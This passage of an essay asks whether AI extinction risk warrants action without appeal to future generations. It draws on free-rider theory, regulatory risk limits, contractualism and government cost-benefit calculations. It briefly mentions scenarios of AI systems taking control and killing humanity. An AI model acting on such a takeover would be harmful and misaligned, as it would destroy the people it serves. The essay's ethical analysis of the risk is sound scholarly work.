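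Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that predictions of extinction are not. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and a 10% forecast isn't refuted if nothing happens. But people who make such forecasts can also make predictions about smaller events, which can be tested. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event does happen, the panel sees a one-in-four chance that it will be by 2031. An event of that size would not show that AI can kill a tenth of humanity, and some of the forecasters expect that it would frighten governments into preventing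 the larger disaster.

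## Does self-interest give one person a reason to act?

Suppose a 25-year-old British man accepts that he has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 50. He has a selfish reason to want that chance lower. Whether he also has a selfish reason to work on lowering it depends on how much his own work would change his chances.

He has a stronger selfish reason to guard against road accidents than against AI, even though his assumed risk from AI is larger, because he can do more to reduce his risk on the road. His chance of dying in a road accident over the same years is about one in a thousand, a tenth of his assumed risk from AI. Always wearing a seat belt cuts that chance roughly in half, a reduction of 500 in a million, whatever other drivers do. Spending his whole career on AI safety might lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million.

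### Public goods and free riders

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this is a general problem. It defines a public good as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from the rest of a group once any member has it. National defence is the usual example. A lower risk of extinction fits at least as well, since anyone who prevents the catastrophe also saves everyone who did nothing to help.

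A free rider is someone who enjoys such a good without contributing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people have an incentive to free ride when the benefit each receives depends mainly on what others contribute, each person gives up more by contributing than he gets back from his contribution, and his decision has little effect on what others do. All three conditions hold for our young man. If enough other people work to make AI safe, he will live without having helped, and if too few do, his help will almost certainly not save him. Either way, he does better by spending his time on something else. When everyone reasons like this, the work goes undone, and they all face a danger that each of them would have given something up to remove.

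Olson thought the size of the group matters a great deal. In what he called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the good that providing all of it himself is worth his while. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking, and they may or may not cooperate. In a latent group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Olson argued that rational members of a latent group will not act together unless someone coerces them or offers a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance for union members. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The eight billion people whom AI might kill are an extreme example of a latent group.

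Olson assumed that everyone in a large group wants the collective good and agrees on how to get it, and he still concluded that the group would fail to act. His best evidence is that no major state in modern history has been able to live on voluntary contributions instead of taxes, even though states can call on patriotism, a shared culture and an obvious need for law and order. This weakens the hope that people will act once they see that AI might kill them. Even if Nanda and Alexander convinced everyone of their probabilities, each selfish person would still have reason to leave the work to somebody else.

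The thesis is too strong as a description of how people behave, since many do donate, volunteer and vote. They want others to think well of them, and they want to think well of themselves. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which such motives weaken as the group grows. It also says that people hate being the "sucker" whose effort lets others take it easy, and that some therefore hold back even when they would gain by contributing.

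### What a career is worth to the person who has it

Suppose the young man values his own life at roughly $10 million, meaning he would pay about $10 for each one-in-a-million cut in his risk of dying. A career that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a million is then worth about $10 to him. It adds at most 29 minutes to the 55 more years he can expect to live.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an assumption, and a gifted researcher might do much better. But it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to change the conclusion about self-interest. If the career costs him $1 million in lost earnings, he breaks even only if his work alone reduces the risk by ten percentage points. All but the most pessimistic estimates put the entire risk at ten percent or less.

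The result changes completely once he cares a little about other people. Let Δ be the reduction in risk, L the value he puts on his own life, N the number of other people, and w the weight he gives each of them compared with himself. The career is then worth

Δ × L × (1 + wN).

With w at one thousandth and N at eight billion, this comes to about $80 million. His own survival accounts for $10 of it.

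Someone who gives a stranger's life a thousandth of the weight of his own would think the deaths of 1,000 strangers as bad as his own, and would pay $10,000 to save one of them. On Alexander's figures, GiveWell's charities save a life for less than half of that, so he should already be donating. Most people who could afford to do this don't, which suggests that their weights are lower. But the conclusion holds even at a much lower weight. A weight of one in 80,000 is enough to justify giving up $1 million, and someone with that weight would pay only $125 to save a stranger's life.

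A less obvious assumption is that concern adds up, so that eight billion strangers matter eight billion times as much as one. Few people feel this way. If the man cares about the rest of humanity combined only as much as he would about a hundred lives like his own, the career is worth about $1,000 to him, and he should turn it down. So the near-term argument doesn't require longtermism here, but it does require some willingness to multiply concern by the number of people affected.

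### The comparison with voting

Political scientists have long puzzled over why anybody votes, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan offered an answer with the same structure as the calculation above. A selfish voter's expected benefit is the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote multiplied by a modest personal gain, which comes to next to nothing. A voter who cares about her fellow citizens multiplies the same chance by the benefit to the whole country. In a reasonably close election, the chance of deciding the result shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the electorate, while the number of people affected grows with it. The two effects cancel out, so an unselfish person can have as good a reason to vote in a country of 300 million as in one of three million.

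Suppose that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, and that the better candidate would bring each of 300 million people a benefit worth $100. A voter's own expected benefit from voting is a thousandth of a cent, while the total expected benefit is $3,000. If she gives each fellow citizen a tenth of the weight she gives herself, she should value her vote at about $300, which is more than enough to justify spending an hour on it. At a weight of one thousandth, her vote is worth about $3, and she might reasonably stay at home. The AI calculation gives a much higher figure at the same weight mainly because each person has a life at stake rather than $100.

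Aaron Steelman draws the opposite lesson in *The Paradox of Voting*. He accepts that people should help others, but says that a single vote almost certainly helps nobody, so an hour spent volunteering or visiting friends and family would do more good. Olson makes a similar claim about unselfish people in general in *The Logic of Collective Action*, where he compares them to a man who tries to hold back a flood with a pail and whom even the people he means to help would consider a crank. Both writers treat a very small chance, or a very small effect on each person, as though it were zero. Multiplied by hundreds of millions of people, it can amount to more good than the hour would do. Steelman may still be right about a given voter, but to show it he would have to compare the expected good from the vote with the good done in the hour.

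The comparison with voting is too favorable to work on AI in one respect. Polls and past results give a fair idea of how often one vote could matter, but there are no similar data on how often one career prevents an extinction. The work could also do harm. Just as a voter can back the worse candidate by mistake, a safety researcher can make a discovery that mostly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. If he is only slightly more likely to help than to harm, the possible harm cancels most of the $80 million.

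### Lifland's two objections

Eli Lifland, who doubted that the near-term case could make AI the top priority, also objected to people giving their own survival as the reason to work on it. He argued that it would very likely make sense for someone who cared only about himself, his family or a small community to enjoy life, which is unlikely to involve hunkering down to solve AI alignment. He conceded that self-interest might motivate useful work, but warned against relying on incoherent justifications.

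A selfish person who came to believe they had a 10% chance of dying before fifty would do better to save less for retirement and travel sooner than to retrain as a researcher. But people who would give up nothing by doing the work do have a selfish reason to do it. If a software engineer has two equally pleasant and equally well-paid offers, one of them in AI safety, the reduction in their own risk is a reason worth $10 to take that one. Others may want the job for the salary or for the admiration of their friends. Olson called such rewards selective incentives, and they would be equally good reasons to take the job if the work had no effect on the risk.

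Lifland also objects to caring about everyone alive today but nobody who comes later. He calls this "incompletely relative", a phrase from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit was attacking the self-interest theory, which holds that each of us has most reason to do whatever makes his own life as a whole go best. The theory lets a person favour himself over others but not the present over later parts of his life. Parfit thought this position could be challenged from both sides. If a man may ask why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's, he may also ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in thirty years. If he answers that all times count equally, a moralist can ask why all people don't count equally too.

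Someone who counts all living people equally but ignores future people holds the reverse of that position, because they are impartial between people but not between times. Lifland asks why someone who doesn't care about future people should care about people far away as much as people nearby.

A person-affecting view excludes people who might never exist, but it still counts people who are far away in time or space. Robert Adams (1989) questioned whether defenders of self-interest owe Parfit any special argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself gives no argument for his view that pain matters in a way that the smell of eucalyptus does not. Parfit would say that this difference is obvious and the difference between persons and times is not, but Adams points out that this reply again relies on comparing intuitions.

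The objection is harder to avoid for someone who cares less about people the further they are from him. Suppose he gives each living stranger a thousandth of the weight he gives himself, and each future person a millionth. The living then count for as much as eight million of him. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, they count for as much as a hundred million. The same multiplication that gave him a reason to care about AI now makes future generations his main reason. He can avoid this by giving future people no weight or by denying that concern adds up across people, but the second option also loses him most of the $80 million.

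### Cheap acts, families, bargains and powerful people

Supporters of the selfish version can reply that most of what they ask for would cost each person little. Suppose a law would cut the young man's risk of dying from AI from 1% to 0.5%. At $10 million for his life, the law is worth $50,000 to him. He should want it even if it raised his taxes by thousands, though he would have to subtract whatever he personally hopes to gain from AI arriving sooner. A law also deals with free riders because, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, when people vote on whether everyone must pay for a public good, nobody can hope to enjoy it at the others' expense.

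But someone has to get the law passed, and Olson observed that lobbying is itself a public good. If a letter to a legislator has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the matter, its selfish value to the writer is half a cent. So self-interest gives a person almost no reason to write the letter, though it gives them good reason to support the law when a pollster asks, or to vote for it if they are already in the polling booth.

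Caring about family and friends gives him a somewhat stronger reason to act. If he cares about five relatives as much as about himself, and about a hundred friends a tenth as much, the career is worth $160 to him instead of $10. Most people would not call this motive selfish, and it may be what first makes the danger feel real, but it covers too few people to justify years of work.

People can also agree to contribute if others do. David Hume observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows that the project fails without him, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A million citizens who pledge money to AI safety are like Hume's thousand people, and need something like a tax to make them pay. The few companies that build the most advanced AI systems are closer to the two neighbours. Each can see whether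 the others are keeping an agreement to take fewer risks, so such an agreement could serve the selfish interests of the people who run the companies.

The argument from self-interest works best for people with great power or wealth. A billionaire who would pay $100 million to lower her own chance of death by one percentage point has a selfish reason to spend that much, if the money would achieve it. Humanity would then be what Olson calls a privileged group, and everyone else would get the added safety for free. She would probably fund too little of it, since a selfish donor stops when spending another million is no longer worth it to her, however much it would benefit eight billion others.

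For everybody else, self-interest supports the concern claim, since paying attention takes little effort and may change a person's own plans. It only partly supports the policy claim. A selfish citizen can consistently think her government should do much more about AI, and vote accordingly, but she has no selfish reason to campaign for it. Self-interest can't support the priority claim, which ranks ways of doing good, because a purely selfish person has no use for such a ranking. Anyone who gives up a better-paid career to work on AI needs to care, at least slightly, about a very large number of strangers.

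## Does ordinary morality condemn the risk without appeal to distant generations?

Someone with no selfish reason to work on AI safety may still object strongly to the risk AI companies impose on her. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this objection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he called it a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In the worst case he described, according to Courthouse News, AI systems take control and human civilization becomes "collateral damage". His objection would be just as strong if no more children were ever born.

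### Risk without consent

Some developers put the danger from AI in the same range as the chance that a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers will fire, which is about 17%. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10% and 25%. He was including harm that people, organizations and states might do with AI, and he did not say in that passage how many people would die or by when.

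In Russian roulette, each player points the gun at his own head, but in Russell's version the players point it at other people, who never agreed to play. Someone who pulls the trigger on a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the chamber is empty, and we can see why without knowing how many descendants she might have had.

Pedestrians don't consent to the small risk of death that every driver imposes on them. Airliners fly over people who will never board one, and few people who live downwind of a nuclear plant chose to have it there. If everyone exposed to such risks had a veto, most of ordinary life would stop. The consent argument therefore has to explain why AI is different from driving, either because the risk is too large or because the people at risk get too little in return.

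Regulators have set numerical standards for acceptable risk. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. It regards one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the American nuclear regulator's 1986 safety goals, a reactor may add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risk of sudden accidental death, an increase of about one in two million a year. Aviation authorities ask designers to show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

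The table compares some of these figures with two levels of AI risk, each spread evenly over 25 years.

| Source of risk | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| American nuclear reactor, for its neighbours (safety goal) | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Industrial risk that Britain regards as broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| British roads, average resident | about 1 in 40,000 |
| Highest tolerable industrial risk to the British public | 1 in 10,000 |
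| AI, if it has a 1% chance of killing you within 25 years | 1 in 2,500 |
| AI, if it has a 10% chance of killing you within 25 years | 1 in 250 |

An AI industry that only just met the British limit would have a 0.25% chance of killing each of us over 25 years. A 1% risk is four times that limit, and a 10% risk is forty times. So the consent argument can work at probabilities too low to make AI a young person's most likely cause of death. If progress is slow, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives figures that put a 25-year-old's risk by 2050 between 0.1% and 1%, a range that includes the limit.

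British guidance is stricter still about accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. A 1% chance of human extinction over 25 years averages twice that limit, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, would object that the last two rows of the table are opinions. Severe nuclear accidents are also so rare that engineers have to calculate their probability, but they can start from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. This is a real difference, but it doesn't clearly favour the developers, because a company that wants to run a reactor can't get a licence until it has estimated the risk and shown that it is low enough. The objection is also weak coming from a company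 whose own chief executive puts the risk far above the limit.

The size of a risk can't alone determine whether it is acceptable, since people accept large risks for large benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that exposing someone is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. A pedestrian eats food that arrives by lorry and takes buses and taxis that put other pedestrians at risk, and the law makes drivers carry insurance in case they hit her. Russian roulette plainly fails the test, because the victim gains nothing from the game.

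AI is somewhere in between. Its developers promise new medicines and higher productivity, which might benefit nearly everyone, and a person who is old or ill might accept the risk as a patient accepts dangerous surgery, a comparison Bostrom has made. But a subsistence farmer in Malawi bears the same risk as a shareholder in California and can expect to gain much less. Nor could she be compensated afterwards if everyone were dead. She would need compensation in advance, perhaps a share of the profits, and some say in the terms, but at present she has neither.

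If the risk is anywhere near what Amodei says, the consent argument therefore implies that developing AI under present conditions is wrong. Development could still become acceptable if developers brought the risk under a limit, or if governments agreed on terms that the people at risk would accept. The argument supports the policy claim well but the priority claim much less, because the duty falls on those who impose the risk and those with the power to stop them. A doctor who has nothing to do with AI wrongs nobody by staying in medicine. The argument also gives nobody a reason to deflect an asteroid, though a longtermist would be just as concerned about that risk.

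### Duties to particular people

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that this includes protecting them from dangers other people create. If AI may kill their children, the duty extends to AI. But the duty is to do what will actually protect the child, such as fitting a car seat or keeping vaccinations up to date. One parent can do very little to change the risk from AI, so for most parents the duty amounts to supporting a government that will act, much as they rely on a government for clean water.

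Governments have such duties to their citizens, and some lawyers think these duties are already part of international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an obligation to regulate AI on the right to life. The ban on arbitrary killing binds only the state and its agents, so it would cover an army's autonomous weapons but not a private laboratory. The legal case for regulating the laboratory has to rely on the state's further duty, affirmed by the United Nations Human Rights Committee in 2018, to protect people from foreseeable threats that others pose to their lives.

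People now alive hold this right, so a court could apply it without estimating how many people will live in the distant future. The argument is weakest for people in other countries. A government clearly owes protection to people on its own territory, but it is much less clear what the United States owes the billions of people abroad whom an American company puts at risk.

### Contractualism

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects on her own behalf, and many small objections do not add up to a large one, which makes the theory very different from utilitarianism.

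In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons a contractualist might give for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist cannot object, and the end of civilization, apart from its effects on people, is not a loss to any particular person. On this account, it would still be terribly wrong for an AI to kill everyone. If every couple freely chose to have no children, a contractualist could object only to the distress and hardship of the last generation.

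Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that a contractualist need not ignore merely possible people. If they are right, causing extinction is worse than Finneron-Burns thinks. The near-term argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because both sides accept that the people who would die have a valid objection.

People can also object to caution, which is a harder problem for the near-term argument. A healthy 25-year-old can object to a 1% risk of death, but a man dying of a disease that AI might soon cure can object to a delay. If faster progress would raise his chance of survival by ten percentage points, he may have the stronger objection. Contractualists don't add people's objections together, so for them it makes no difference that many more people are in the 25-year-old's position than in the dying man's. A utilitarian could add the objections, even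 while counting only people alive today.

### Toby Ord's five foundations

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord offers five moral grounds for reducing existential risk. One, based on the present, is the near-term argument about the deaths of everyone now alive. Another, based on the future, is the longtermist argument. The other three are harder to classify as either near-term or longtermist.

Ord's appeal to the past draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. We inherited languages, medicines and institutions that we did nothing to create, and we may owe it to our ancestors to pass them on. *Do We Owe the Past a Future* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2022) bases the duty on sacrifice. It argues that when someone gives up a great deal because she reasonably judges that this will enable others to achieve a greater good, they wrong her by failing to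 promote that good. Finneron-Burns doubts that such sacrifices give us a duty to prevent extinction. Even if they do, we can fulfil that duty only if there are people to inherit from us. The argument therefore depends on future generations, although the duty is to the dead and doesn't grow with the number of people still to come.

Ord also writes of civilizational virtues, treating humanity as if it were a single person who can be prudent or reckless. He thinks it is now behaving like an impulsive adolescent. But we think recklessness is especially foolish in adolescents because they have most of their lives ahead of them. Someone who gives no weight to humanity's long future can still call AI companies callous towards people alive today, but has much less reason to call humanity imprudent.

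His last ground is that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it or act for moral reasons. AI complicates this ground because, as Finneron-Burns points out in *'Humanity'*, if we define humanity by its capabilities, it could continue without any humans. If a machine civilization killed all of us but reasoned, composed music and explored the galaxy, it might keep whatever cosmic significance we have.

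In the same paper, Finneron-Burns discusses a related view from the philosopher Johann Frick. He thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacity for language, reason, art and science and its sense of its own history, and that we can cherish it without wanting there to be more people. Finneron-Burns agrees that one can protect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. Someone who shares Frick's view must therefore want there to be future people, and can think extinction would be a special kind of loss, but has no reason to accept Bostrom's multiplication by 10²³.

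### Experiments on Parfit's comparison

Most people do not seem to start from that view. Yglesias drew on Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make it more plausible that survivors could rebuild. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the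 difference between the second and third. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

They also changed the question for some participants. In one version the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the lesser disaster and go on to a long future, and in a fourth they told participants that this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The researchers tested 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, as well as 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

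| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, excluding those who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Those excluded made up a sixth of the British group that got the plain question and a third of the Oxford group. The 86% is based on only 28 existential risk supporters.

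On the plain question, Parfit was right about most people. Their answers were consistent with counting deaths, since the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of humanity and extinction kills only the remaining 20% as well. The near-term argument needs people to judge this way. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that we should prevent it.

One short paragraph about the long term roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people partly neglect the long-term consequences until someone mentions them. Participants may instead have taken the instruction to "remember to consider" those consequences as a hint about the right answer. Either way, the public's ordinary view of extinction is compatible with caring about the future, even though it doesn't start from that concern.

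Existential risk supporters fit Nanda's and Alexander's arguments least well. Most of them found extinction uniquely bad without being reminded of the long-term future, so concern for that future probably did move many people who already cared about the cause, even if they could have given other reasons.

A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked people in the United States and China about priorities. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction within a century would be bad. Americans who rated possible reasons gave the most support to the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. So people endorse reasons that go beyond the victims when they see them on a list, even if few rely on them in Parfit's comparison.

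When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in an earlier sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be the top priority. The public seems to accept the concern claim and much of the policy claim, but to reject the priority claim.

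### Children, grandchildren and the sense that extinction is extra bad

A critic may suspect that the near-term argument tacitly relies on concern for future generations. Many people who worry about AI mention their grandchildren, some of whom aren't born yet. Many also feel that everyone dying at once would be worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century, which looks like concern for the people who would then never be born.

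The psychology paper *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes longtermism as "very much synonymous" with a large degree of concern for later generations. But ordinary care for descendants differs from longtermism in three ways. It is partial, so a grandmother cares more about her own grandchildren than about other people's. It weakens for more distant generations, and few people feel anything for a descendant in the year 2400. And it usually concerns how well descendants live if they exist, so a woman who hopes for grandchildren does not think her daughter does wrong by having none.

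Concern for descendants has to fade quite fast. Suppose that each of a woman's descendants has two children, as she does, and that she cares half as much about each person in a generation as about each person in the one before. She then has two children at full weight, four grandchildren at a half and eight great-grandchildren at a quarter. Each generation counts for two in total, so over thousands of generations her distant descendants together matter far more to her than her children. If her concern instead falls to a quarter with each generation, the totals are 2, 1, ½ and so on, which never add up to more than 4. Her children then account for at least half of her concern for her descendants, as seems true of most parents.

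It's also hard to care how well future people live without caring how many there are. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, sets out the problem in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*. If a future has five billion people whose lives rate 8 out of 10, raising them to 8.1 and adding five billion others at 7 looks better, since the original people gain and the extra lives are good. Moving all ten billion to 8 looks better again, because the people at 7 gain much more than the others lose. The result is the original future with twice as many people, so adding people seems to have made it better.

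Karnofsky does not think this settles the matter, and his imaginary non-utilitarian feels tricked. Karnofsky is still sure that AI risk is important because he thinks the danger is very large and neglected, though he says he would be less convinced if it were very small. Someone who shares his doubts does not need to solve the puzzle to object to a substantial chance that everyone now alive will be killed.

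Part of the feeling that extinction is extra bad concerns people alive today. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model in which people who expect to die are more impatient to consume. Having children can offset this impatience when a person faces only her own death, because something she cares about will continue, but not when she faces the risk of extinction, which would kill her children too. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler makes a similar point in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Many would lose interest in looking for a cure for cancer or writing a history. Their lives would become emptier, which is a loss to people alive today, even though it depends on whether anyone comes after them.

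The ordinary moral case against the risk doesn't require impartial concern for trillions of future people. But suppose someone thinks extinction is much worse than the death of 99% of humanity, and would still think so if the living had no children and no unfinished projects. She probably values the long future itself, and she should say so, because the eight billion deaths can't explain why she thinks extinction is so much worse.

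### Leech's common-cause argument

Gavin Leech tries to avoid choosing among these values. In *Existential risk as common cause* he imagines someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. She should want to prevent extinction, because nobody can enjoy art when everyone is dead. The same reasoning works for friendship, knowledge, justice, tradition and almost anything else people value for its own sake.

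Leech recognizes that the argument so far is nearly trivial, since almost everybody agrees that the end of the world would be bad. The more interesting claim is that preventing it is the most important thing to do. He supports this by arguing that one lifetime spent promoting art directly is unlikely to outweigh all the art of the future. This step assumes that one should promote as much of a value as possible and that future instances of it count. An art lover who accepts it has a longtermist's reason to prevent extinction, but one based on art rather than happy lives. Leech's separate argument for people who care only about those now alive is more tentative. He says they probably have to act too if extinction has perhaps a 1% chance of happening within one lifetime.

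A reader replied that the argument also works in reverse, since extinction would end all suffering, cruelty and injustice. Leech answered that few people mainly value the absence of such things. The argument has another weakness when applied to AI. If AI systems made great art and could appreciate it, someone who valued only art might not mind if no humans were left to enjoy it.

Leech also lists people who can ignore his argument. They include those who put the people close to them ahead of any number of strangers, and those who think we should honour a value in our own conduct rather than try to increase it in the world. A Kantian thinks she must not lie, even if her lie would prevent ten lies by other people. But the consent argument and the duties of parents and governments appeal most directly to these people. A Kantian may feel no obligation to maximize the number of future symphonies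 and still refuse to work for a company that risks other people's lives.

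## Would a government's ordinary cost-benefit test justify more spending?

When American officials consider a safety rule, such as a new standard for car brakes, they routinely multiply the number of deaths they expect it to prevent by a sum called the value of a statistical life, then compare the result with the rule's cost. They could do the same for work that makes AI less likely to kill people, without first deciding whether future generations matter.

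The sum is based on what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for a dangerous job. American agencies rely mainly on wages.

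Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this calculation to threats to humanity in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). If American agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen, the death of all Americans is a loss of about $1,300 trillion. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, which makes the expected loss about $217 trillion. Removing even a hundredth of the risk would therefore be worth about $2.2 trillion in American lives alone. Shulman thought this would cost far less, and that the benefits were probably more than a thousand times the cost.

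The same reasoning has been applied to asteroids. Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs should strike about once in a million centuries. Even if it killed every American, the expected loss at $4 million a life would be only $1.3 billion a century, or $13 million a year. That is still enough to pay for some telescopes, and similar arguments helped NASA get money to search the sky.

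Nobody could pay $1,300 trillion, which is more than forty times what the United States produces in a year. Similarly, someone who would pay $400 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death usually doesn't have $4 million to avoid certain death. The $1,300 trillion is only a step towards valuing small changes in risk. The changes Shulman and Thornley consider are small enough for this method, at about one in 18,000 a year for each American, which is less than the one in 10,000 that economists often use.

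We also can't tell from wages whether people would pay more to avoid a disaster that would kill their children and friends along with them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that some catastrophic deaths should count for more than traffic deaths, much as British and American officials have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths because dying of cancer is more unpleasant.

Officials may not always follow their own figures. A commenter under *[Saying an old thing in a new way]*, a forum post that restates the case using the official value of $11.8 million per American, doubts that this value informs much of what the Transportation Department does. Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that failed the test. Congress does not have to apply it when writing a budget. The test is therefore ordinary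 for a rule about AI, but less so for funding a research programme.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley worked out the case in much more detail in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take their estimates for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is constant over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade.

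Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of at most nine billion people. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore at least five ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average down to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. (On the 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite, it is closer to eight.)

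Like Carlsmith's 7.9%, Ord's 10% for AI includes catastrophes that people might survive. If half of that 10% came from catastrophes that killed few people, the total risk would fall from 17% to about 12%. But the calculation of benefits doesn't use the total risk, which matters only because it limits how much risk can be removed.

The authors then list things the American government could do. For pandemics, it could develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, make laboratories safer, and build a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar germs. To reduce nuclear risk, it could take missiles off hair-trigger alert and keep AI out of the systems that launch them. For AI, it could fund research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how those systems work, and what rules and institutions should govern them.

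The pandemic measures would cost about $300 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI, and round the total of about $320 billion up to $400 billion. They assume the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in the coming decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
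2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At the Transportation Department's lowest value of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and officials discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%. Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if the lives of children not yet born are given no value.

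Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Health economists often use a less generous value, $50,000 for a year of healthy life. If officials used $100,000, roughly that old figure adjusted for inflation, the original 0.1-point cut would be worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would fail the test.

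The size of the cut in risk matters most and has the least support. The paper's argument for a cut of 0.1 percentage points is that, across an enormous number of imagined worlds that fit what we know about our own, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. By the paper's own estimate, only about 18 or 19 worlds in a thousand would have a catastrophe to prevent, so the package would have to prevent about one in 18 of those catastrophes. The 0.5-point estimate means preventing more than a quarter of them.

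### The same sum for AI alone

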